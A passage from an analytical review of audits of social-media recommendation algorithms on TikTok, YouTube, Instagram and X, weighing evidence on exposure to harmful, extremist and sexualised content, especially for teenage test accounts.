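| Avoidant | 13% / 11% | 12% / 9% |

The accounts' viewing affected their feeds much more than their earlier searches did. All the feeds began with similar shares of distressing videos but had diverged by the second day. The share kept growing for several days in the engaged accounts' feeds, while in the others it fell sharply and then levelled off. This is strong evidence that TikTok shows more distressing videos to accounts that spend time on them, even without a like or a follow.

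Engaged accounts that had searched for help saw more supportive videos and about a third fewer potentially harmful ones than those whose search terms had expressed distress. Still, nearly one in five videos shown to the help-seeking accounts was potentially harmful. Each group had only five accounts, so the size of the difference between the groups is uncertain.

The largest groups of "potentially harmful" videos were those that encourage people to diagnose themselves and relentlessly cheerful ones that dismiss real distress. Videos about suicide and self-harm were somewhat less common. The table of results also gives a harmful share for the feed alone, about 42% for both engaged groups. That figure can't be right if the 27% and 18% are correct, because search results made up only 14 of the roughly 290 videos each account saw.

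Jamie and colleagues also conclude that a single search has a lasting effect, since mental-health videos never disappeared from the avoidant accounts' feeds. The evidence for this is weak. Every account in the audit had searched, so there was no control to show how many such videos a new account gets anyway. Labelling errors could also explain many of the mental-health videos counted in the avoidant accounts' feeds. When the researchers checked 100 videos by hand, the model had flagged every video about mental health, but only 63% of the videos it flagged were on the topic. That fits 12 correct flags and seven false ones, or a false-positive rate of about 8%. Correcting for false positives lowers the avoidant accounts' share from about 12% to 4%, and the engaged accounts' share from 45% to 40%. The difference between watching and avoiding therefore remains, but the search may not have had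 a lasting effect.

Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, more directly tested the effect of searching. Their 36 accounts, in France, Italy and Sweden, had stated ages from 13 to 40. In April 2026 the accounts scrolled through the feed, searched for terms from seven categories of harm, such as gambling, drugs and disordered eating, and then scrolled again. Between 35% and 56% of the search results were harmful, compared with 9% to 44% of the feed beforehand. After the searches, the harmful share of the feed was within a few percentage points of its earlier level.

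However, the accounts moved to the next video after half a second to a second and had no rule for watching harmful videos longer, so searching was the only interest they showed. Together with the results from Jamie and colleagues, this suggests that a search matters less than what the person watches afterwards. It doesn't support the conclusion that search, rather than amplification by the recommender, is the main route to harmful content, because the accounts gave the recommender few signs of interest to amplify. The samples were also small, with about 100 videos per step for each combination of country and age, so the audit could have missed a lasting rise of several percentage points in any one combination.

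The absolute levels need even more caution. The estimated harmful share ranged from 22.5% to 48.6% in feeds that the accounts only scrolled through. The definition of harm included sexually suggestive videos, which were the largest category and which TikTok allows for adults. Cohen's kappa between the model's labels and those of native speakers was only 0.42. Before Saffari and Pierri corrected for the model's errors, no French age group exceeded 32%. The correction raised the estimate for 40-year-olds in France to about 49%, a change larger than most of the differences between countries.

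### YouTube before and after viewing histories

Worries about recommendations and extremism centred on YouTube long before they turned to TikTok. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* (Whittaker, Looney and colleagues, 2021) reviews four studies from 2015 to 2019 that collected recommendations through YouTube's programming interface. In one, Ribeiro and colleagues gathered two million recommendations and found a route from moderately controversial channels to the far right. In another, Ledwich and Zaitsev found that YouTube steered traffic toward mainstream channels.

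These studies mapped which videos and channels YouTube linked to one another, using programs with no viewing history to collect the links. They could show that a path to extremist videos existed, but not whether YouTube was more likely to offer it to someone who had already watched such videos, which is the main concern about unwanted preferences.

Whittaker and colleagues tested YouTube in early 2019 with three accounts that subscribed to the same ten far-right and ten apolitical channels. All three were inactive for a week. Then one account played mostly far-right videos, another played mostly apolitical ones, and the third stayed inactive. The researchers classed a video as extreme if it justified or glorified violence or starkly dehumanised a group, and as fringe if it was radical but did neither.

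The account that watched far-right videos became twice as likely to see extreme videos and 1.39 times as likely to see fringe ones. Extreme videos also appeared higher on its homepage, at a median position of 5, compared with 10 for moderate videos. The researchers found no significant effect on Reddit using the same design. On Gab, a smaller network popular with the far right, they compared three timelines and found no promotion of extreme posts, but technical problems limited the test to five sessions.

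Chance could explain much of the YouTube result, because there was only one account for each behaviour and only 85 extreme videos in total. The accounts had also subscribed to far-right channels, so some of the extreme videos may have come from those channels. The result is decent evidence that YouTube personalised the homepage toward the far right in 2019, but provides little evidence about whether it led people to more extreme material than they had already sought out.

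Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They used 100,000 automated browsers that weren't signed in but kept YouTube's cookies. Each browser trained by watching 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political groups, ranging from very left to very right. It then recorded the homepage, opened a random training video, and followed the recommended next video 20 times. The researchers submitted the study in August 2022, so it describes YouTube before then.

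To place a video on a political scale, the researchers looked at who had shared it on Twitter. They counted how many prominent left-wing (L) and right-wing (R) figures those people followed, and calculated

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

which runs from −1 to +1. A video counts as very right if its slant is at least 0.6.

The homepage largely matched what the accounts had watched. The top recommendation was very left for 58% of the very-left accounts and very right for 65.5% of the very-right accounts. The match was weaker across the first eight recommendations, at 34% for the very-left accounts and 48% for the very-right ones. About 16% of the very-left accounts had a right-leaning video at the top, and about 8% of the very-right accounts had a left-leaning one.

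The share of very-right videos recommended to very-right accounts rose 37% from the start of the recommendation trail to the end. Very-left accounts had no comparable rise. The very-right and very-left videos themselves barely became more extreme. Their average slant moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left accounts.

That is reassuring about one kind of escalation, but the measure has a narrow range. It averages only videos that already count as very left or very right, so the score can't fall below 0.6 or rise above 1 on either side. It also reflects the politics of a video's audience more than what the video contains, so a campaign speech and a call for violence would get the same score if the same people shared them.

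Haroon and colleagues therefore also counted recommendations of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had listed as problematic, including conspiracy and white-identity channels. These channels' share of recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to a peak of 2.5% at the tenth, but 36.1% of the accounts received at least one such recommendation.

The two figures are compatible because a small chance of exposure at each step adds up over many steps. If an account has a 2% chance of meeting such a channel at each of 20 independent steps, its chance of meeting at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The 2.5% is the share of the feed that is problematic, which is relevant to whether YouTube is full of extremism. For the risk of a first contact, the relevant figure is the 36.1% of accounts that encounter any.

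The accounts received about 90,000 recommendations of problematic channels in total, an average of 0.9 each. If YouTube had distributed these at random, about 59% of the accounts would have received at least one. Only 36% did, so the real recommendations weren't independent. They were concentrated in fewer accounts, which received two or three each on average.

Politics explains only part of the concentration. The very-right accounts received 22,146 such recommendations and the centrist ones received 16,101, nearly three-quarters as many, so most of the exposure would have happened without any interest in the far right. The list of channels is broad, covering socialists and religious conservatives as well as conspiracy theorists. The researchers' source lists included 38% of all recommended channels at the first step but only 22% by the twentieth, so the audit probably undercounted problematic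 channels later in the trail.

By contrast, YouTube Shorts, the company's rival to TikTok, seems to lead viewers away from political videos. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) compared general videos with ones about the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's 2024 election, at different watch times, and found that recommendations quickly moved from politics to entertainment, according to Pecher and colleagues. This resembles what happened to the vaccine accounts on TikTok. It doesn't show that Shorts would move away from a harmful topic as quickly, particularly if that topic is entertaining.

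### X after the 2024 election

In 2021, a sock-puppet audit of X, then called Twitter, by Bandy and Diakopoulos found that the algorithmic feed increased exposure to niche partisan accounts and reduced exposure to sources popular with both sides, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025). The largest recent audit, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. Its accounts, run by AI models, chose whom to follow from X's suggestions and then spent equal time on the algorithmic and chronological feeds.

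| Kind of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed | Relative change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% (14.4 to 69.7) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% (23.7 to 41.6) |
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% (9.1 to 19.8) |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% (15.8 to 31.9) |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% (−14.6 to 2.1) |

A post counted as toxic if standard software for detecting abusive language scored it above 0.5. It counted as polarising if it set social groups against each other in a moral conflict, for instance by blaming one for a threat. Someone using the algorithmic feed would see four or five more polarising posts in every hundred. This result is more certain than the one for toxic posts, which has a very wide interval.

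The averages combine very different results for different users. The algorithmic feed raised the share of toxic posts by 80.3% for left-leaning accounts but made no significant difference for right-leaning accounts. Left-leaning accounts didn't necessarily see more toxic posts overall, because the paper gives no separate baselines for the two groups, and the right-leaning accounts may have followed people who already posted more of them.

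Right-leaning posts gained 22.3% for left-leaning accounts and 24.5% for right-leaning ones. Left-leaning posts did not gain for left-leaning accounts and fell by 17% for right-leaning ones. This looks more like a general push toward the right, with some added personalisation for right-leaning users, than personalisation alone. If X had only been giving people more of what they agreed with, left-leaning accounts would have seen more left-leaning posts. Pecher and colleagues report that another audit during the campaign, by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, also found that X amplified right-leaning content for new accounts.

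But a general push could occur without a political setting in the algorithm. The algorithmic feed includes posts from people the user doesn't follow, and in the weeks after a Republican victory, many of the most widely shared posts may have come from the right. The comparison measures the whole effect of switching feeds and can't separate the effect of ranking from that of the wider choice of posts. X has also changed its ranking since then, so the percentages describe an earlier version of the system.

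The audit is still the best evidence here that an engagement-based feed can serve people more hostile material than they would get from the accounts they follow. It doesn't establish that the feed learned this from the audited accounts' behaviour, because it had no comparison group that behaved neutrally. The TikTok mental-health audit does show a feed responding to behaviour, but it has no baseline for what the platform shows everyone.

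### The results side by side

The comparisons differ so much that the percentages can't rank the platforms.

| Platform and date | Audit | Topic | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, June–August 2024 | *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* | Gaming and food | The account's early feed, and accounts with the other interest | 67.4% gaming and 52.3% food; rise after about 66 and 140 videos |
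| TikTok, September 2025 | Pecher and colleagues | US politics, vaccines, climate change, flat earth | Cooking videos in the same feeds | Politics stayed prominent; cooking displaced the other topics |
| TikTok, January 2026 | Jamie and colleagues | Mental health | Engaged, passive and avoidant accounts | 45% of the feed if engaged, 16–20% if passive, 11–13% if avoidant |
| TikTok, April 2026 | Saffari and Pierri | Several kinds of harmful content | The same accounts' feeds before and after a search | 35–56% of search results harmful; no clear lasting change in the feed |
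| YouTube, early 2019 | Whittaker and colleagues | Far right | An apolitical account and an inactive one | Extreme videos twice as likely |
| YouTube, before August 2022 | Haroon and colleagues | US politics | Five political groups, and successive steps along a trail | Mostly congenial homepages; little growth in extremity; problematic channels at most 2.5% of recommendations but met by 36.1% of accounts |
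| YouTube Shorts, published 2025 | *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* | South China Sea, Taiwan's election | General videos | Quick shift toward entertainment |
| X, November 2024 | *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* | Toxic and polarising posts | The same accounts' chronological feeds | Toxic posts up 39.2%, polarising posts up 32.3% |

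## What journalists, campaign groups and authorities found with test accounts

Academic audits have mostly covered politics, hobbies and mental health, while journalists and campaign groups have looked for more harmful material, often with accounts registered as 13-year-olds. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 automated accounts on TikTok and found that viewing time was central to what the app recommended, according to *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (Xue, Corso and colleagues, 2025). Most later investigations used a dozen accounts or fewer, and few had a control.

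### Instagram accounts that followed young gymnasts

In 2023 the Journal tested what Instagram's video feed, Reels, would recommend to an adult who follows children. Reporters set up accounts on newly bought devices and followed only young gymnasts, cheerleaders and other teenage and preteen influencers. Reels then showed the accounts risqué footage of children, overtly sexual videos of adults and advertisements for major brands, according to Fox Business' report on the findings, *Instagram's algorithm delivers toxic video mix to adults who follow children*. When the accounts also followed some of the children's other followers, the recommendations included adult pornography and videos that sexualised children.

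The reporters chose this behaviour because they had noticed that such children often have many adult men among their followers, and that many of the followers also showed an interest in sexual content. Collaborative filtering can detect this pattern and recommend sexual content to new accounts that follow the same children. Experts who spoke to the Journal gave a similar explanation. Jonathan Stray, one of the researchers who tried to define amplification, added that niche content gives a much stronger signal than content of general interest.

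Software that recognises content may make the problem worse. The New York Times' *On Instagram, a Jewelry Ad Draws Solicitations for Sex With a 5-Year-Old* (2024) describes tools at Meta, Instagram's owner, that compare new images with existing ones and identify users who have shown interest in similar pictures. Researchers and former employees thought these tools probably helped attract the men who responded to the advertisement.

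Meta called the Journal's results a manufactured experience that doesn't represent what billions of users see. That objection is fair against claims about typical users, but the Journal was imitating a small group it had observed on the platform. A more serious weakness is that the Journal ran no control. Sexual videos of adults are popular, so an account that followed adult gymnasts might have received some too, but the sexualised footage of children is much harder to explain by popularity.

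The Canadian Centre for Child Protection ran similar tests and got similar results. It also found that Instagram regularly recommended pictures of clothed children who appear in a US database of confirmed abuse images. The Journal told Meta about its results in August 2023, and the Centre was still finding sexualised posing by children and adults in mid-November.

Current and former employees told the Journal that Meta already knew its algorithms tended to gather such content together. Vaishnavi J, Meta's former head of youth policy, said that a safety review before the launch of Reels had advised Meta either to improve detection or not to recommend videos showing children, and that Meta did neither at the time. Meta denied that it had neglected child safety and said it had tested Reels for nearly a year.

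Reporters at The Wall Street Journal and researchers at Stanford and the University of Massachusetts Amherst found that Instagram's recommendations guided people with a sexual interest in children to accounts selling illegal material (*Instagram Connects Vast Pedophile Network*, 2023). Meta set up a task force in response and said it was removing tens of thousands of suspicious accounts a month. Press reports in 2019 had already said that YouTube's recommendations grouped videos of children together.

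### Self-harm and body image

For Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), a researcher ran three TikTok accounts in July and August 2025, registered as 13-year-olds in France. The researcher watched videos about sadness or mental health twice and skipped everything else, for three to four hours in total. TikTok showed all three accounts sad videos in the first five minutes, before the researcher had shown any interest in them. After 15 to 20 minutes, almost every video in the feeds was about mental health, and up to half were sad or depressive. Two accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and the third did within three hours.

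The manual accounts had no control, but Amnesty later ran 12 automated accounts, some of which watched only benign videos as a baseline. For the others, researchers copied between 150 and 393 videos from the history of one of the manual accounts. They then collected 201 recommendations per account without sending further reactions.

When watched sad videos made up 4.9% of the cloned history, almost 13% of the new recommendations were sad videos. When they made up 7.6% of the history, 16% of the recommendations were. Amnesty concludes that TikTok multiplies the share of sad content. However, the 4.9% is a share of all the videos in the history, including those the account skipped. Someone who rewatches sad videos and skips most others has shown a far stronger interest in them than 4.9% suggests, so TikTok may not have recommended more sad videos than the account appeared to want. A comparison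 with the baseline accounts would be more informative, but Amnesty's discussion of the results doesn't give the percentage of sad videos in their recommendations.

The test does show that watching a small number of videos is enough to affect TikTok's recommendations, since 4.9% of even the longest history is fewer than 20 videos. Watching videos about self-harm had a weaker effect, but it still led to more of them.

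The highest combined share of depressive and self-harm videos in the automated test was 21.4%, well below what the manual accounts saw. Amnesty suggests this could be because some of the original videos had disappeared and because a real phone may send TikTok more information. The manual accounts also kept rewatching sad videos, so their feeds could keep adapting, whereas the automated test measured feeds at a single moment. The uncertainty is larger than Amnesty's confidence intervals imply, because the calculation treats videos from two accounts as independent and every history came from the same manual account.

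TikTok didn't comment on the findings. Earlier in 2025 it had answered a letter from Amnesty with a list of well-being measures, most of which already existed when Amnesty did its first TikTok research in 2023.

The Center for Countering Digital Harm, formerly the Center for Countering Digital Hate, reported even faster exposure in late 2026. Its researchers posed as 13-year-old boys on six TikTok accounts in Ireland, the UK and the US. They paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building. *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two hours of scrolling produced 6,781 recommended posts. One account received suicide or self-harm content within five minutes, and another received harmful advice on changing one's looks within eight. By the second hour, one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's own rules, according to the Center's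 *Protect Kids from Online Harm*.

Minutes are a poor way to compare such a test with ordinary use. If each account scrolled for two hours, it went through about 1,130 posts, or one every six seconds. Xue and colleagues cite a study in which the median TikTok user watched about 90 videos a day. At that rate, eight minutes of the test would cover most of a day's viewing, and two hours would cover nearly two weeks. A 13-year-old would still encounter such material quickly, but for most children it would take longer than eight minutes.

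The Center also reports that its accounts received 19 times as many suicide and self-harm recommendations after researchers simulated worsening body anxiety. That could be a rise from one post to 19 or from 20 to 380. The accounts had also been running for longer by then, and only a control that ran for the same time without simulating the anxiety could show how much of the rise came from the simulated anxiety.

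In another 2026 test by the same group, YouTube recommended videos promoting extreme thinness and calorie restriction to simulated teenagers, according to the OECD's *YouTube's AI Algorithm Continues to Recommend Harmful Eating Disorder Content to Teens* (2026). Protections differed between regions.

The highest figures come from the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity that Ian Russell founded after his 14-year-old daughter's suicide. Using accounts that simulated a 15-year-old girl, it classed 97% of 300 Instagram Reels and 96% of 242 TikTok videos as harmful, according to CARE's *Tik Tok and Instagram accused of targeting children* (2025). Amnesty's 21.4% and the Foundation's 96% are both TikTok figures from 2025 reports, but the accounts behaved differently and the two groups defined harm differently. Neither figure estimates the share of harmful videos in an average teenager's feed.

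### Sexual content shown to 13-year-olds

In 2024 the Journal published another test of Instagram, this time with accounts registered as 13-year-olds. Over seven months, the accounts watched moderately racy videos in full and skipped everything else, according to The Daily Beast's *Instagram Pushes Sexual Content to Accounts for 13-Year-Olds*. Instagram began recommending videos from sex-content creators after about three minutes of this viewing. Within a few short sessions, it had largely replaced comedy and stunts with a steady stream of sexual videos, including one in which a woman exposed herself, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Recommends Sexual Videos to Users as Young as 13, Study Finds* (2024).

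The accounts had chosen only mildly sexual videos but received explicit ones, so the recommendations escalated as well as personalised the content. The Journal also tried the same behaviour on TikTok and Snapchat, and neither recommended sexually explicit videos. The platforms have different videos and rules, so this comparison can't isolate the role of Instagram's algorithm, but it suggests that a popular video app can avoid this result.

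Meta said it had in the preceding months meaningfully reduced the amount of sensitive content teenagers might see. The Journal got the same results in June 2024, after Meta had placed teenagers in its most restrictive content settings, according to Engadget's *Instagram is reportedly recommending sexual Reels to teens as young as 13*.

TikTok did worse in a 2025 test of its search suggestions. The campaign group Global Witness set up seven accounts in the United Kingdom, registered them as 13-year-olds and turned on TikTok's "restricted mode". It used factory-reset phones with no search history, according to Nicolaci da Costa's *TikTok searches pushed 13-year-olds toward pornographic content, report says*. Three accounts received sexualised suggestions as soon as they used the search bar, and all seven reached pornography within a few clicks, according to Newser's *TikTok Search Prompts Expose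 Teens to Adult Content* (2025).

TikTok hadn't learned an unwanted preference from these accounts, because they had no history. A new account is therefore suitable for testing the default suggestions, and adding a control account with a different interest would help little. The result is evidence of poor filtering, which is a different problem from the one on Instagram, where recommendations were based on what the accounts watched.

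Global Witness first came across the problem in April 2025, and TikTok said it had taken immediate action. The group repeated the test in late July and early August and found sexual suggestions again, according to the BBC's *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report*. TikTok then said it had removed videos that broke its rules and improved its search suggestions.

### Antisemitic content

For *From Bad To Worse*, the Anti-Defamation League and the Tech Transparency Project created six personas of different ages and genders and ran them on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Twitter (now X). The personas searched for conspiracy theories, internet personalities and video games. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter recommended explicitly antisemitic content, and recommended more of it to personas that liked or followed what the platforms suggested. Instagram recommended accounts promoting Nazi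 propaganda and Holocaust denial to a 14-year-old persona. YouTube tailored its recommendations to the personas' interests but didn't recommend antisemitic content.

Something seems to have kept hateful material out of YouTube's recommendations, since a lack of such material probably doesn't explain its better result. In a companion study, the same organisations found that YouTube hosted dozens of hate groups and movements, and had automatically generated channels for neo-Nazi bands. But YouTube does not do better on every harmful topic. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study by Baker and colleagues that used ten accounts posing as boys and young men. In that study, 61.5% of the videos that YouTube Shorts recommended contained misogynistic or similarly problematic content, compared with 34.7% on TikTok.

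A more recent test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, does include controls. In September 2025, analysts created ten TikTok accounts for *Amplifying Antisemitism*, all registered as British 15-year-olds. Eight had an interest, such as left-wing politics, right-wing politics or male lifestyle influencers, and two were neutral. Analysts ran each account by hand for six 15-minute sessions. A bot then scrolled for 15 minutes a day for two weeks, watching videos whose descriptions matched the account's interest.

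The neutral accounts mostly received lifestyle videos, and accounts with no political interest were much less likely to receive antisemitic videos. One account that had shown interest in climate protests and refugees began to receive videos about Palestine, although it had not searched for anything related to the Middle East. By the account's sixth session, TikTok was recommending videos alleging that Jews control governments. In its last manual session, the account interested in male lifestyle influencers received videos that denied or celebrated the Holocaust.

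These journeys fit the idea of a bridge from ordinary to extreme content, but the analysts' own choices contributed to them. In every session, the analysts watched to the end any video they considered relevant, and copied links to the most relevant ones as an extra signal. An analyst who watched a slightly conspiratorial video therefore also influenced what was recommended next. The month was also unusual, with many videos about Gaza and the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk.

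The report doesn't give the overall share of antisemitic videos, but its figures imply that it was below 7%. It states that most antisemitic content fell under conspiracy theories, a theme with 233 of about 6,800 videos. If more than half of the antisemitic videos were among those 233, there were fewer than 466 in total. The selected examples are appalling, but most videos in the feeds were not antisemitic.

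The same report found more overt antisemitism in the "Editor's Picks" section of Rumble, a video site popular on the political right. Every visitor sees the same picks, so they were not personalised.

### Whether children's accounts get a safer feed

Several academic audits have compared accounts registered to younger and older users, and their results conflict. Xue and colleagues ran ten TikTok accounts registered as 13-year-olds and ten registered as just over 18, all in Italy. Each account played 88 videos a day for four days, spending 10 to 20 seconds on each video. One account of each age also searched for terms related to harm. Eltaher and colleagues ran ten accounts registered as 13 or 18 across TikTok, YouTube and Instagram and labelled 3,000 videos by hand. Saffari and Pierri's results from accounts that only scrolled can be split into material TikTok restricts to adults and material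 it bans for everyone.

| Audit | What it counts | Younger accounts | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eltaher and colleagues | Harmful videos while scrolling YouTube | 15% (age 13) | 8.2% (age 18) |
| Xue and colleagues | Harmful videos while scrolling TikTok, labelled by GPT-4o (median account) | 2.3% (age 13) | 3.4% (just over 18) |
| Xue and colleagues | Harmful TikTok search results, labelled by GPT-4o | 27.9% | 28.4% |
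| Xue and colleagues | Harmful videos in a mixed sample, labelled by people | 30% | 52% |
| Saffari and Pierri | Adults-only material on TikTok in Italy | 17.2% (age 13) | 26.7% (age 40) |
| Saffari and Pierri | Adults-only material on TikTok in Sweden | 8.6% (age 13) | 24.5% (age 40) |

Xue and colleagues conclude that TikTok exposes the two age groups to similar amounts of harm, but people who labelled a sample of videos for the study judged 26 of 50 from the adult accounts harmful, compared with 15 of 50 from the young ones. GPT-4o classified the videos from their descriptions alone, and only 59% of those it flagged in this sample were harmful. It must also have missed many, because people found harm in 41 of the 100 videos, more than twice as many as the model's rates would imply. The sample is small, but the evidence for similar exposure is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests.

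The results from Saffari and Pierri may explain some of the disagreement. In Italy and Sweden, younger accounts saw less of the content TikTok restricts to adults. But they didn't see less of the content it bans for everyone, and accounts set to age 13 in Sweden had the highest share of it, at 15.1%. An audit that combines the two categories could find little difference between ages even where age settings partly work. The distinction between the two is tentative, because the model and the human labellers agreed on a harmful video's main category only 29% of the time.

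Eltaher and colleagues' YouTube result is the most worrying of these, but the study had only one scroll-only YouTube account for each age. The researchers also chose the least restrictive parental settings for the younger accounts, to imitate a child whose parents pay little attention. Their definition of harm included mild cases, such as satire on sensitive subjects.

In 2025 the US research centre Cybersecurity for Democracy and several child-safety groups tested 47 safety tools on Instagram's accounts for teenagers. They found that 30 were ineffective or no longer existed and only eight worked fully, according to the BBC's *Instagram teen accounts still show suicide content, study claims*. *TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, and YouTube are failing kids with broken safety features* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that a 2026 test of 86 features across four platforms found more than half broken,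 buried or missing. *A közösségi oldalak gyerekvédelmi funkcióinak 60 százaléka elbukott egy független teszten* (Horváth, 2026) reports that the platforms dispute several of those findings. A broken safety tool makes harm more likely, but counting broken tools doesn't measure how much harmful content the feed contains.

### How authorities use such evidence

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in December 2023 after state investigators used test accounts to pose as children on Facebook and Instagram.

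In Europe, campaign groups have taken their results to regulators. The European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok in February 2024, and Amnesty asked it to take the 2025 findings into account. Amnesty's French branch also filed a complaint with Arcom, the French media regulator, according to Particle.news' *Amnesty France Files DSA Complaint Accusing TikTok of Steering Teens Into Self‑Harm*. Solarova and colleagues report that EU proceedings against TikTok have covered addictive design and default settings for minors. Eltaher and colleagues note that the Commission also opened formal investigations into Facebook and Instagram in 2024.

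In the United Kingdom, rules under the Online Safety Act have required platforms since 25 July 2025 to keep children away from pornography and to adjust their algorithms to block content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes the detailed codes. Global Witness ran its second round of tests just after the rules came into force, so the tests served as an early check on compliance.

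The usefulness of a small test depends on what the authority has to prove. If a platform claims that a safeguard works, results from a few accounts can refute the claim. TikTok told the EU that it prevents concentrated streams of videos about topics such as sadness and hopelessness, but Amnesty's three manual accounts received such streams. The small number of accounts matters less when they all give the same result. If all seven of Global Witness's accounts reached pornography, and they were independent and not selected after the fact, we can be 95% confident that at least 65% of accounts used in the same way would reach it.

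But this doesn't show how many children use TikTok in the same way. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the size of a risk depends on how many people encounter the harm. Regulators can use test accounts to learn what to look for, but the platform has the data to count the people affected. Meta's staff have done both kinds of research. According to PetaPixel, they ran a test like the Journal's in 2021 and got similar results, and an internal analysis in 2022 found that Instagram showed more pornography, gore and hate speech to young users than to adults.

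To decide whether a feed harmed a particular child, a court needs that child's viewing history. Eleven French families are suing TikTok over harm to their children, including two girls who died by suicide at 15. At the British inquest into the death of Ian Russell's daughter, Molly, investigators could examine what Instagram had shown her. About 13% of the 16,000 posts she viewed in her last six months related to suicide, depression or self-harm, and the coroner found that social media had contributed to her death.

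## Whether the findings hold for real users

A test account might watch every betting video to the end, whereas a real user might watch two and put the phone down, or follow six tipsters and search for odds. An audit can establish how a recommender responds to a pattern of behaviour, but not how many people behave that way. Saffari and Pierri advise treating their TikTok results as an upper bound on what the app can serve under simple rules, rather than as an estimate of what real users see.

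Even calling the results an "upper bound" on real exposure is too strong, because the study's accounts left every video within about a second. Someone who lingered on harmful videos could easily see more of them. An audit can overstate or understate real exposure, depending on the rule its accounts follow and the user they are compared with.

### What people watched on YouTube

At first, records of real behaviour seemed to support the audits. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) analysed more than 72 million comments and found that users consistently moved from milder channels to more extreme ones. But comments can't show whether recommendations caused the move.

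Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used a panel run by Nielsen, a market-research company, which logged the desktop browsing of 309,813 American YouTube users from 2016 to 2019. The far-right audience was about 0.05% of the panel in a typical month and didn't grow. Its members were three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites, so their YouTube viewing matched their tastes elsewhere.

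In sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right videos appeared at nearly the same rate throughout, with slightly more near the start. If recommendations were pulling people toward the far right, these videos should have become more common toward the end. The researchers also looked at which page each viewer had visited just before a video.

| Page visited just before | Far-right videos | Left-wing videos | Centrist videos |
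|---|---|---|---|
| A site outside YouTube | 41% | 34% | 40% |
| Another YouTube video | 36% | 40% | 32% |
| YouTube's homepage | 8% | 11% | 9% |
| A channel or user page | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| A search | 6% | 10% | 14% |
| Other | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The researchers stress that viewers were roughly twice as likely to reach a far-right video from elsewhere as from another YouTube video. But YouTube also recommends videos on its homepage. Together, the homepage and other videos accounted for 44% of far-right views, compared with 51% of left-wing and 41% of centrist views. Recommendations could therefore have led to a large minority of far-right views, though there is no sign that they mattered more for the far right than for ordinary news.

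The session test also misses slow changes. If a homepage adapts to someone over several weeks, the change will affect the first video of a new session as much as the last video of a long one. About 80% of sessions contained only one video. The panel also recorded what people clicked on, but not what YouTube offered them.

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) filled this last gap by using a browser extension that saved the recommendations beside each video. The extension recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020. The researchers distinguished "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists, from "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. Only 6% of participants watched any extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on such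 channels. People who had scored high on hostile sexism in a 2018 survey watched far more of both kinds of channel.

Chen and colleagues counted a "rabbit hole" only if someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel than they were watching and did not subscribe to any channel of that type. This happened in 0.01% of video visits and to 3% of participants. Viewers came from outside YouTube in 47% of views of extremist channels, 52% of views of alternative channels, and 42% of views of mainstream news, so outside links mattered only somewhat more for the problematic channels.

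The paper also reports that non-subscribers rarely saw recommendations for these channels. That is true of each individual, but it can mislead, because there were so many non-subscribers that together they received more than half of the recommendations for extremist videos. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel received the other 44.7%.

The strict definition also excludes anyone who had already subscribed, even if a recommendation had led them to subscribe. Chen and colleagues call their count a lower bound for this and other reasons. YouTube had changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce borderline content, and the most susceptible viewers may have found these channels before then. The heaviest viewers of extremist content were only 0.6% of the 1,181 participants, or about seven people, so the study also can't establish much about how YouTube treats them.

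### One recommender, two results

Audits find that the algorithm favours extreme content, while panels find that the algorithm isn't what drives people to watch it. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who also led the 2019 study of comments, and two colleagues call this conflict the amplification paradox. They built a small artificial platform to show that a single recommender can produce both results.

The platform has 600 users, ranging from far left to far right, and 600 items on five topics. There are 200 centrist items, 125 each on the left and right, and 75 each on the far left and far right. Each item has a utility for each user, which is a number that measures how much that user wants it. Extreme items have high utility for a small group of users and very low utility for everyone else.

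The system recommends items consumed by the ten users whose histories are most similar to the user's own. At each step it offers 20 items and the user takes one. All users first do this about 60 times, choosing according to their tastes, so that the system has records to learn from. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues then erase a random user's history, replace it with a single item, and start again.

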